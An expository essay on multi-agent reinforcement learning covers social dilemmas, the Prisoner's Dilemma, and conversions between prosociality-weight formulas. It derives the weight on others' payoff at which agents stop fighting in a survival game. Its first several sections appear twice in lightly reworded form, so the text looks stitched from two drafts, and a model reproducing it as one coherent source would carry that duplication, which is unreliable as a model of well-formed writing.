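# Weighting an agent's own reward against the group's in multi-agent learning, and the threshold at which agents begin to fight

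## Games with mixed motives, and agents that learn to play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action an agent receives a number, its reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. The agents' interests often partly align and partly conflict. When they do, agents that learn only from their own rewards frequently fail to cooperate, even where cooperation would leave all of them better off. One remedy is to train each agent on a blend of its own reward and the group's.

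Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, describe a small survival game that shows the difficulty. Two agents move around a map with patches of food and water. Each agent's supplies of both run down every turn, and an agent that runs out of either loses health until it finds more or dies. Each agent can also hit the other, which reduces the victim's health and transfers one unit of food and one of water to the attacker. Hitting therefore brings an immediate gain, but the game rewards agents only for long-term survival, which requires them to coordinate their movements and avoid fighting.

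An agent that learns only from its own reward has an obvious reason to rob the other, but it would have much less reason if it learned only from the sum of both rewards, because its gain comes out of the other's supplies. The weight on the other's payoff can also fall between these extremes, and the agents presumably stop attacking somewhere in that range. Ivanov and colleagues did see fighting break out once the weight was low enough. The question is how large the weight must be for each agent to leave the other alone.

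### Payoffs, equilibria and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The vocabulary for this question comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a fully cooperative game, everyone receives the same payoff. In a competitive game, the payoffs sum to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

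Their example is football. Teammates who want only to win will pass the ball whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also gets a bonus for the goals he scores himself, some will shoot when they should have passed. This is already a mixed-motive game, but a mild one, because personal goals still help the team. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player can profit by hurting the team, and the game becomes a *social dilemma*. This is a mixed-motive game in which each player can gain by defecting (acting selfishly at the group's expense), though all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

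The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Ivanov and colleagues use the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell goes to the player whose choice labels the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **Defect** | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

The four numbers have conventional names: the temptation T = 15 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 10 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 5 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

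A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 15 and cooperating earns 10. If the other player defects, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection is the best response in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 5 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player could go from 10 to 15 by defecting, so it is not an equilibrium. The players therefore earn 5 each at the equilibrium, although they would earn 10 each if both cooperated.

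*Social welfare* measures how well the group does. Unless stated otherwise, it means the sum of all players' payoffs, which is 20 if both players cooperate, 15 if one defects and 10 if both do. The sum doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided, so 15 and 0 counts the same as 7.5 each. Other measures exist, such as the payoff of the worst-off player. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 5 and lowers the other's by 10. A player who cared only about the sum would therefore always cooperate, while one who cares only about their own payoff always defects.

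Two separate temptations are at work in this table, and it helps to keep them apart. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (10 against 5).
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited (10 against 0).
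- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other (20 against 15).
- At least one of *greed*, T > R, and *fear*, P > S.

Greed is the incentive to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the incentive to defect to avoid being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, and with these payoffs they are equally strong, at 5 points each. In a dilemma with only one of them, the best response depends on what the other player does. Without greed, for instance, a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate, while one who expects defection still does best to defect.

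### From a single choice to a long life

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the survival game has no "defect" action. An agent takes hundreds of small actions, most of them steps in some direction, and the effect of each depends on where all the agents are and how hungry they are.

Researchers model situations like this as a *Markov game*. At every moment the game is in some *state*, which in the survival game would include both agents' positions, supplies and health. All agents act at the same time. Their joint action, together with some chance, determines the next state and the reward each agent receives. An agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent currently observes. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less:

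$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The return plays the role of the payoff in a one-shot game, and learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected return.

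In the long game, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. Leibo and colleagues relate the long game to the small table by treating the choice of a policy as a single move. They class one set of policies as cooperative and another as defecting, have agents play the long game in each pairing, and record the average returns. Two cooperative policies get R each, and two defecting policies get P each. When a defecting policy meets a cooperative one, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. If these four numbers satisfy the conditions above, the long game is also a social dilemma. Because aggressiveness varies continuously, someone still has to choose the cut-offs that define the two sets, and policies between the cut-offs belong to neither.

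For larger groups, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a social dilemma by three requirements. The sum of all agents' returns is higher when any one agent cooperates than when it defects. Each agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating against at least one combination of the others' policies. Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

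Two Markov games that reduce to the same four payoffs can also be quite different to learn. In a one-shot game, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, but in a Markov game an agent has to learn how to do either. Hitting a moving rival, for example, requires aiming, which an agent doesn't need to walk to the nearest food.

### Why agents trained on their own reward tend to defect

The simplest way to train several agents in a shared environment is to give each one its own reward and an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm. Agents trained this way are called *independent learners*. Each treats the others as part of its environment, but the others are also learning, so the environment keeps changing as they update their policies.

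When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, players can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does this well enough to sustain cooperation between self-interested players. The folk theorem, a family of results, states that in a long enough repeated game, almost any division of payoffs can be a Nash equilibrium if it leaves each player at least as well off as they could guarantee for themselves. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can mutual defection, and the theorem doesn't determine where a pair of learners will end up.

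From random starting points in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, independent learners come to defect with high probability. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to how they improve. At each update, a learner changes its policy to raise its return against the other's *current* policy, without accounting for how its own behaviour will alter what the other learns next.

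Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the exact condition under which cooperating more benefits a player when both players respond only to the other's last move. A player's reciprocity, *r*, is the chance that it cooperates after the other has corporated minus the chance that it cooperates after the other has defected. With the payoffs used here, one extra act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 5. It also raises the chance that the other player cooperates in the next round by that other player's *r*, and the other's cooperation adds 10 to the first player's payoff. Cooperating more therefore benefits a player only if 10*r* is greater than 5, that is, if the other player's *r* is above one half.

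Tit-for-tat has an *r* of 1, which easily passes the threshold of one half, but a beginner probably won't pass it. If one picks a player's two probabilities at random between 0 and 1, *r* exceeds one half only one time in eight. So a new learner usually faces a partner against whom it does better by defecting a bit more, and its partner is in the same position. Once both defect whatever the other does, *r* is 0 for each, and neither has any reason to cooperate more.

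The same process might lead agents to fight in the survival game. One agent finds that hitting another brings it food and water, so it hits more often. This makes the victim's surroundings more dangerous, and the victim learns to hit too. The first agent experiences the retaliation as another hazard in its environment, with no sign that its own earlier attacks caused it, and the best reply to a dangerous neighbour may well be to strike first.

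There are real exceptions to this tendency, though. Wolfe and Plotkin find that a large population of selfish learners settles on unconditional defection when all learn at the same speed, but reaches stable cooperation when their learning speeds vary enough. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study a pair of agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value, remember one round, and never stop making occasional random moves. For some payoffs and settings, these agents spend most of their time in cooperative strategies. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a similar learner, playing against itself, can arrive at a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. All three results concern the repeated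 Prisoner's Dilemma, with two actions and a memory of one round. Agents that share a map for a lifetime have far more to learn, and I would be slow to extend these results to them.

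## Games with mixed motives, and agents that learn to play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action an agent receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that earn more reward. The agents' interests often partly align and partly conflict. When they do, agents that learn only from their own rewards frequently fail to cooperate, even where cooperation would leave all of them better off. One remedy is to train each agent on a blend of its own reward and the group's.

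Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, describe a small survival game that shows the difficulty. Two agents move around a map with patches of food and water. Each agent's supplies of both run down every turn. An agent that runs out of either starts to lose health, and it dies when it has no health left. Each agent can also hit the other, which reduces the victim's health and transfers one unit of food and one of water to the attacker, so the attacker benefits immediately. But an agent earns its reward only by staying alive for a long time, and to do that the two have to coordinate their movements and avoid fighting.

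An agent that learns only from its own reward has an obvious reason to rob the other. It would have much less reason to if it learned only from the sum of both rewards, since its gain comes out of the other's supplies. The weight on the other's payoff can also be set anywhere between these two cases, and the agents presumably stop attacking somewhere in that range. Ivanov and colleagues did see fighting break out once the weight was low enough. The question is how much weight each agent must put on the other's payoff before it leaves the other alone.

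### Payoffs, equilibria and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The terms for this question come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, sort games by how the players' payoffs relate. In a fully cooperative game, everyone receives the same payoff. In a competitive game, the payoffs sum to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

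Their example is football. Teammates who want only to win will pass the ball whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also gets a bonus for the goals he scores himself, some of them will shoot when they should have passed. This is already a mixed-motive game, though a mild one, because the goals that earn a bonus still help the team. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player can profit by hurting his team. The game has become a *social dilemma*: a mixed-motive game in which each player can gain by defecting (acting selfishly at the group's expense), though all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

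The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Ivanov and colleagues use the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell goes to the player whose choice labels the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Defect | 15, 0 | 5, 5 |

The four numbers have conventional names: the temptation T = 15 for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R = 10 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 5 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

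A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 15 and cooperating earns 10. If the other player defects, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is the best response in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium here because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 5 to 0, while mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 10 to 15 by defecting. The players therefore end up with 5 each, although both would earn 10 if they cooperated.

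*Social welfare* measures how well the group does. Here it means the sum of all players' payoffs, which is 20 if both players cooperate, 15 if one defects and 10 if both do. Other measures exist, such as the payoff of the worst-off player. The sum doesn't reflect how the payoffs are divided, so 15 and 0 counts the same as 7.5 each. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 5 and lowers the other's by 10, so a player who cares only about their own payoff always defects and one who cared only about the sum would always cooperate.

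Two separate temptations are at work in this table, and it helps to keep them apart. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (10 against 5).
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector (10 against 0).
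- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other (20 against 15).
- At least one of *greed*, T > R, and *fear*, P > S.

Greed is the incentive to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the incentive to defect to avoid being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, and with these payoffs each is worth 5 points. In a dilemma with only one of them, the best response depends on what the other player does. Without greed, for example, a player does best to match the move they expect from the other player.

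### From a single choice to a long life

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the survival game has no explicit "defect" action. An agent takes hundreds of small actions, mostly movements, and the effect of each depends on where all the agents are and how hungry they are.

Researchers model situations like this as a *Markov game*. At every moment the game is in some *state*, which in the survival game would include both agents' positions, supplies and health. All agents act at the same time. Their joint action, together with some chance, determines the next state and the reward each agent receives. An agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent currently observes. Its *return* is the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less:

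$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The return plays the role of the payoff in a one-shot game, and an agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected return.

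Cooperation and defection become properties of whole policies. Leibo and colleagues connect the long game to the small table by treating the choice of a policy as a single move. They class some policies as cooperative and others as defecting, let agents play the long game with each pairing, and record the average returns. Two cooperative policies give R, two defecting policies give P, and a mixed pair gives T to the defector and S to the cooperator. If these four numbers satisfy the conditions above, the long game is a social dilemma too. Researchers still have to decide which policies belong in which set. Because aggressiveness varies continuously, they must choose cut-off points, and policies in the middle fall into neither set.

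For larger groups, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give a version with three requirements. The sum of returns is higher when any one agent cooperates than when it defects. For every agent, defecting earns it more than cooperating against at least one combination of the others' policies. Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

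In a one-shot game, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, but in a Markov game an agent has to learn how to do either. Hitting a moving rival, for example, is harder to learn than walking to the nearest food because it takes aim. Two games that reduce to the same four payoffs can therefore be quite different to learn.

### Why agents trained on their own reward tend to defect

The simplest way to train several agents together is to give each one a single-agent learning algorithm and its own reward. Agents trained this way are called *independent learners*. Each treats the others as part of its environment, but the others are also learning, so that environment keeps changing as their policies change.

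When self-interested players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation this way. More generally, a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that in a long enough repeated game, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone can be a Nash equilibrium. These equilibria include mutual defection as well as cooperation, and the theorem doesn't predict which one a pair of learners will reach.

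Independent learners often end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, attribute this to how each learner updates its policy. Each update moves the policy in the direction that raises the learner's return against the other's *current* policy, without accounting for how its own behaviour will alter what the other learns next. From random starting points in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such learners come to defect with high probability.

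Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the exact condition under which cooperating more raises a player's payoff when both players respond only to the other's last move. The other player's reciprocity, *r*, is its chance of cooperating after the player has cooperated minus its chance of cooperating after the player has defected. With the payoffs used here, one extra act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 5 but raises the other's chance of cooperating in the next round by *r*, and the other's cooperation adds 10. Cooperating more therefore raises the player's payoff only if 10*r* is greater than 5, that is, if *r* is above one half.

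Tit-for-tat has an *r* of 1, well above the threshold of one half. A new learner will probably fall below it, because *r* exceeds one half only one time in eight when a player's two probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. So most of the time a new learner faces a partner against whom it does better by defecting slightly more, and its partner is in the same position. Once both defect whatever the other does, *r* is 0 on each side and neither has any reason to start cooperating again.

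The same process might occur in the survival game. One agent finds that hitting another brings it food and water, so it hits more often. This makes the victim's surroundings more dangerous, and the victim learns to hit too. The first agent experiences the retaliation as another hazard of the map, with no sign that its own earlier blows caused it, and the best response to a dangerous neighbour may well be to strike first.

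There are exceptions to this tendency, though. Wolfe and Plotkin find that a large population of selfish learners settles on unconditional defection when all learn at the same speed, but reaches lasting cooperation when their learning speeds vary enough. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study a pair of agents that keep a running estimate of what each action is worth, remember one round, and never stop making occasional random moves. For some payoffs and settings, these agents spend more time on cooperative strategies than on defection. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a similar learner, playing against itself, can arrive at a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. All three results concern the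 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two actions. Learning to play it is much simpler than learning to share a map for a lifetime, so these results give only limited reason to expect cooperation in the survival game.

Outside such cases, independent learners seem to need extra help. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), which studies agents that choose whom they play with, lists possible aids, including signals about the other agent's behaviour and changing patterns of interaction. Another option is to keep the learning algorithm and change the reward, for example by giving weight to the others' payoff.

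### Taking too much, leaving the work to others, and attacking

Defection can take quite different forms when agents act in an environment. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studies two of these forms, each in its own apple-collecting game.

In Harvest, agents pick too many apples. Apples grow back faster where more apples are still hanging nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. The agent that picks an apple gets all of it, while the slower regrowth hurts everyone who would have picked there later. Economists call this a commons dilemma. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which agents leave the shared work to others. Apples grow only if somebody clears waste out of the water supply, which is in a different place from the orchard. An agent earns nothing while it cleans, and the agents that stay in the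 orchard eat the apples.

Attacking is a third form. In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents also collect apples, but each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while after two hits. A hit earns no reward in itself, so the only motive is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone. The game has both temptations of the Prisoner's Dilemma: greed, because a rival who is out of play picks nothing, and fear, because a peaceful agent may lose its own turns to an aggressive one. Unlike overharvesting, which harms everyone in the area, an attack harms a particular agent, and does so immediately.

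From here on, *fighting* means only this third form, using an action that directly damages another agent. Such an action isn't always a defection. In both of the games that Hughes and colleagues use, agents can fine each other with a beam, which they can use to punish those who overharvest or shirk. The blow in the survival game has no such public use built into it. It injures the victim and transfers some of the victim's food and water to the attacker, so the pair's combined loss is the victim's health.

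## The weight on others' payoff and the formulas that express it

To blend an agent's own payoff with the group's, Ivanov and colleagues give each agent (1−λ) times its own payoff plus λ times the sum of all payoffs, and they call λ the *prosociality coefficient*. The sum already contains the agent's own payoff, so the formula simplifies. Writing $p_i$ for the payoff of agent $i$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_i + \lambda \sum_{j} p_j \;=\; p_i + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

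The agent's own payoff always counts in full, and λ is the weight on each other agent's payoff. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, while one with λ = 1 values every agent's payoff as much as its own and so maximises the sum. At λ = 0.5, a point for another agent is worth half a point of its own. With two players, λ = 1 is the even split between oneself and the other, though 0.5 is easily misread that way.

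At λ = 0.5, the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section turns into this game:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 15, 15 | 7.5, 15 |
| Defect | 15, 7.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

A player now gets 15 against a cooperator and 7.5 against a defector, whichever move it makes. With slightly more weight on the other's payoff it would always cooperate, and with slightly less it would always defect. The threshold in this game is therefore λ = 1/2.

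### Converting between formulas

Other researchers use different formulas for the blend, which give the same agent a different weight. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) compares four versions from earlier work on altruism in games. One is the blend above. Another adds α times the sum of all agents' payoffs to the agent's own payoff, where α is zero or greater. A third weights the agent's own payoff by 1−β and the group's mean payoff by β. The last weights the agent's own payoff by 1−δ and the total of the other agents' payoffs by δ.

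Their Theorem 3 gives the exchange rates. For a group of *n* agents, a weight of α in the second version corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha n}{1+\alpha n}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

Substituting λ = α/(1+α) into the blend gives own payoff plus α times the sum, all divided by 1+α. Dividing every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which strategy is best for anyone, so the two versions have the same Nash equilibria. The other conversions can be proved the same way.

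This suggests a rule for any formula of this type, which is to divide the total weight on another agent's payoff by the total weight on one's own. In "own payoff + α·sum", for example, the agent's own payoff appears once by itself and once inside the sum, so its total weight is 1+α. Another agent's payoff has weight α, so the ratio is α/(1+α).

The rule also handles *reward exchange*, a scheme from Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. An agent then ends up with

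$$s\,p_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p_j$$

Dividing the second weight by the first gives λ = (1−s)/((n−1)s). The table lists the conversions and how each formula expresses λ = 1/2.

| Formula | λ | λ = 1/2 with 2 agents | λ = 1/2 with 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| own + α·sum of all | α/(1+α) | α = 1 | α = 1 |
| (1−β)·own + β·mean of all | β/(n(1−β)+β) | β = 2/3 | β = 7/8 |
| (1−δ)·own + δ·sum of the others | δ/(1−δ) | δ = 1/3 | δ = 1/3 |
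| reward exchange, share s kept | (1−s)/((n−1)s) | s = 2/3 | s = 1/4 |

The same threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore appear in print as 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 1/2. The formulas also cover different ranges. No finite α reaches λ = 1, whereas the δ formula goes beyond it, because an agent weights everyone equally at δ = 1/2 and weights each other agent more than itself above that value. Theorem 3 stops at δ = 1/2 for this reason. Reward exchange passes the same point when agents keep less than 1/n of their rewards.

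### Why the number of agents matters

Two rows of the table depend on the size of the group. Suppose two research teams each study a game with seven agents and report a weight of 0.5 on the group. The first team puts that weight on the sum of all seven payoffs, so λ = 0.5. The second puts it on the mean, so each agent has a weight of 1/2 + 1/14 = 8/14 on its own payoff and 1/14 on each other agent's, which makes λ = 1/8. An agent in the first team's game will give up one point if another agent gains more than two, while an agent in the second team's game will do so only if the other gains more than eight.

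The mean causes a further problem when researchers vary group size. With β fixed at 0.5, λ is 1/(n+1), which is 1/3 for two agents and 1/8 for seven. If cooperation fails in the larger group, the cause may be a harder game or the lower weight each agent puts on any other agent's payoff.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) also uses λ for the weight on others, but applies it to the others' average payoff. Its agents all pursue the same goal only when λ reaches n−1, where n is the number of agents. In a group of seven, that threshold is 6, so a λ of 1 in that paper equals 1/6 on the scale used here.

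Reward exchange can mislead in the opposite direction. With seven agents, one that keeps a quarter of its reward gives each of the others an eighth, so λ is 0.5, even though the agent seems to be giving nearly everything away. In their later work on Markov games, Willis and colleagues chose which shares to test by the ratio between what an agent keeps and what any one co-player receives from it, reasoning that an agent typically chooses between taking a benefit itself and leaving it to one other agent. That ratio is 1/λ, so their range of 20:1 to 1:1 corresponds to λ from 0.05 to 1.

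### The same trade-off as an angle

Some researchers express the weight as an angle called *social value orientation*, a term from social psychology for how much a person values other people's outcomes relative to their own. *RACE-SM* (2024), a study of automated cars merging onto a motorway, traces the geometry to a ring model by Griesinger and colleagues. A person's own payoff runs along the horizontal axis and others' payoff along the vertical, and the person's orientation is the direction in which they would like to move. Zero degrees is pure self-interest, and 90 degrees is concern only for others.

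The usual way to turn the angle θ into a reward is

$$\cos\theta \cdot \text{own reward} + \sin\theta \cdot \text{mean reward of the others}$$

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines an agent's reward this way, and *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) does the same for a car and a pedestrian. The rule above gives λ = tan θ/(n−1). With two agents, an angle of 45 degrees gives λ = 1, and λ reaches the threshold of 1/2 at about 27 degrees. With seven agents, 45 degrees gives only λ = 1/6, and λ reaches 1/2 at about 72 degrees.

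A second use of the angle has no equivalent in λ at all. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a target. They compute the angle that the actual rewards form, which is the arctangent of the others' mean reward divided by the agent's own. The agent then receives its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between this angle and its target:

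$$r_i - w\,\lvert \theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{actual}} \rvert$$

Suppose an agent with a target of 45 degrees and its partner both receive 10. The actual angle is 45 degrees, so there is no penalty. If the partner's reward rises to 20 while the agent's stays at 10, the angle becomes 63 degrees and the agent is worse off. Under the weighted sum, any positive λ would have made it better off. McKee and colleagues' formula penalizes agents when the division of rewards departs from a target, so a result for "agents at 45 degrees" may concern quite different motives depending on which formula the experimenters used. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) presents both formulas and uses the weighted sum. The angle is still in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses social value orientation for the altruistic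 part of its agents' reward and adds a separate preference for fairness.

### Sum, minimum or logarithm

Converting two weights to λ makes them comparable only if both apply to the same measure of welfare. Ivanov and colleagues try the worst-off agent's payoff as well as the sum. The reward then becomes (1−λ)·own payoff + λ·lowest payoff, so λ is no longer a weight on each of the other agents' payoffs. When the agent is itself the worst off, for example, its reward equals its own payoff whatever the value of λ.

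When agents weigh the minimum instead of the sum in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 10 and defecting is worth 15(1−λ), because the lowest payoff is then 0. Cooperating is therefore better once λ exceeds 1/3, a lower threshold than with the sum. Against a defector, the player's own payoff and the lowest payoff are both 0 if the player cooperates and both 5 if it defects, so defecting is the best response at every λ up to and including 1. At λ = 0.4, agents that weigh the minimum can sustain mutual cooperation but can also get stuck in mutual defection, whereas agents that weigh the sum always defect.

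Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each payoff by its logarithm before blending. The simplification from the start of this section still applies, and gives the logarithm of one's own payoff plus a weight times the logarithms of the others' payoffs. Because logarithms measure proportional change, taking a point from an agent that has two matters more than taking it from one that has twenty, so the blend favours more equal outcomes.

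The cost is that the threshold now depends on where the payoff scale starts. In Xu and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a weight of

$$\frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

This requires all payoffs to be positive, and the sucker's payoff here is 0. Adding 1 to every payoff in the table gives a threshold of about 0.16, and adding 5 gives about 0.26. With the plain sum, the threshold is 0.5 in both cases. Apt and Schäfer prove that adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change the threshold for the plain sum.

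### Welfare at each step or over a lifetime

In a long game, a designer must also decide when to measure welfare. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two approaches. The short-term approach combines the agents' rewards at each step, and each agent adds up the results over time. The long-term approach first estimates every agent's long-run return and then combines the estimates. When welfare is a sum and every agent is present throughout, the two are mathematically equivalent because the order of addition doesn't matter.

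For the minimum the order does matter. Ivanov and colleagues imagine a controller that hands out one reward at each of two steps, to either of two agents. A reward is worth 1, but if the same agent gets both, its second is worth 2. Someone always gets nothing at each step, so the step-by-step minimum is 0 whatever the controller does, and it has no reason to prefer one allocation to another. The minimum of the long-run returns is positive only if the agents take turns, so a controller that maximises it will alternate. (One that maximises the sum gives both rewards to the same agent.)

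The two approaches can differ even for the sum when agents live for different lengths of time. Suppose the only reward in a game is −1 on dying, and an agent collects the step-by-step sum only while it is alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that dies at step 300, after its partner has died at step 200, has a return of about −0.18. If it died at step 199 instead, it would get −0.14, because it would not receive its partner's penalty. Agents with the full weight on the group can therefore learn to race each other to die first. If the designer combines long-run returns, both deaths count whoever dies first, so dying at step 199 gives −0.27 and the agent does better to live longer. The survival game also penalises death, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the very poor results of step-by-step blending there to this race.

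### A setting, a preference or a contract

In Ivanov and colleagues' work, the designer uses λ to change the signal that the agents learn from, then judges them by the original payoffs. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the weight as a preference that each agent already has, and they try to infer it from behaviour. This is difficult because an agent might help another out of altruism or because it likes the activity itself. They find that observing the same agent in different groups helps to separate these motives. Their scale also includes negative weights, for agents that want others to do badly.

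In reward exchange, agents agree by contract to give each other part of their real rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues describe villagers who are cutting down a shared forest too fast and agree to each give a fixed share of their timber to the others. Each villager then gains less from cutting an extra tree and has a stake in the trees the others will cut later if the forest survives.

The totals therefore differ. When both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate at λ = 0.5, their blended rewards total 30, though the game's payoffs total only 20. The extra 10 is harmless in a training signal, but the game's payoffs could not fund it as an actual payment. Under the equivalent exchange, with s = 2/3, each player gives away a third of its 10 and receives the same amount back, so the total remains 20.

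Willis and colleagues object that altruistic training signals often leave the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent might have no good reason to adopt one. Such an agent could rationally sign a contract that leaves everyone better off, but the contract requires a currency that all agents value equally and some means of enforcing the agreement. A developer who trains all the agents needs neither and can set λ in the code.

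## Where the threshold comes from in a one-shot game

Suppose that a selfish act raises an agent's own payoff by $g$ and lowers the other agents' payoffs by $\ell$ in total. An agent with prosociality coefficient λ counts its own payoff in full and everyone else's at the weight λ, so the act changes its blended payoff by

$$g - \lambda \ell$$

The agent does better by committing the act if this is positive, that is, if

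$$\lambda < \frac{g}{\ell}$$

The fraction g/ℓ is the act's *gain-to-harm ratio*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 5 and lowers the other player's payoff by 10, so the ratio is 1/2. This is the weight at which cooperating and defecting had equal payoffs in the blended table.

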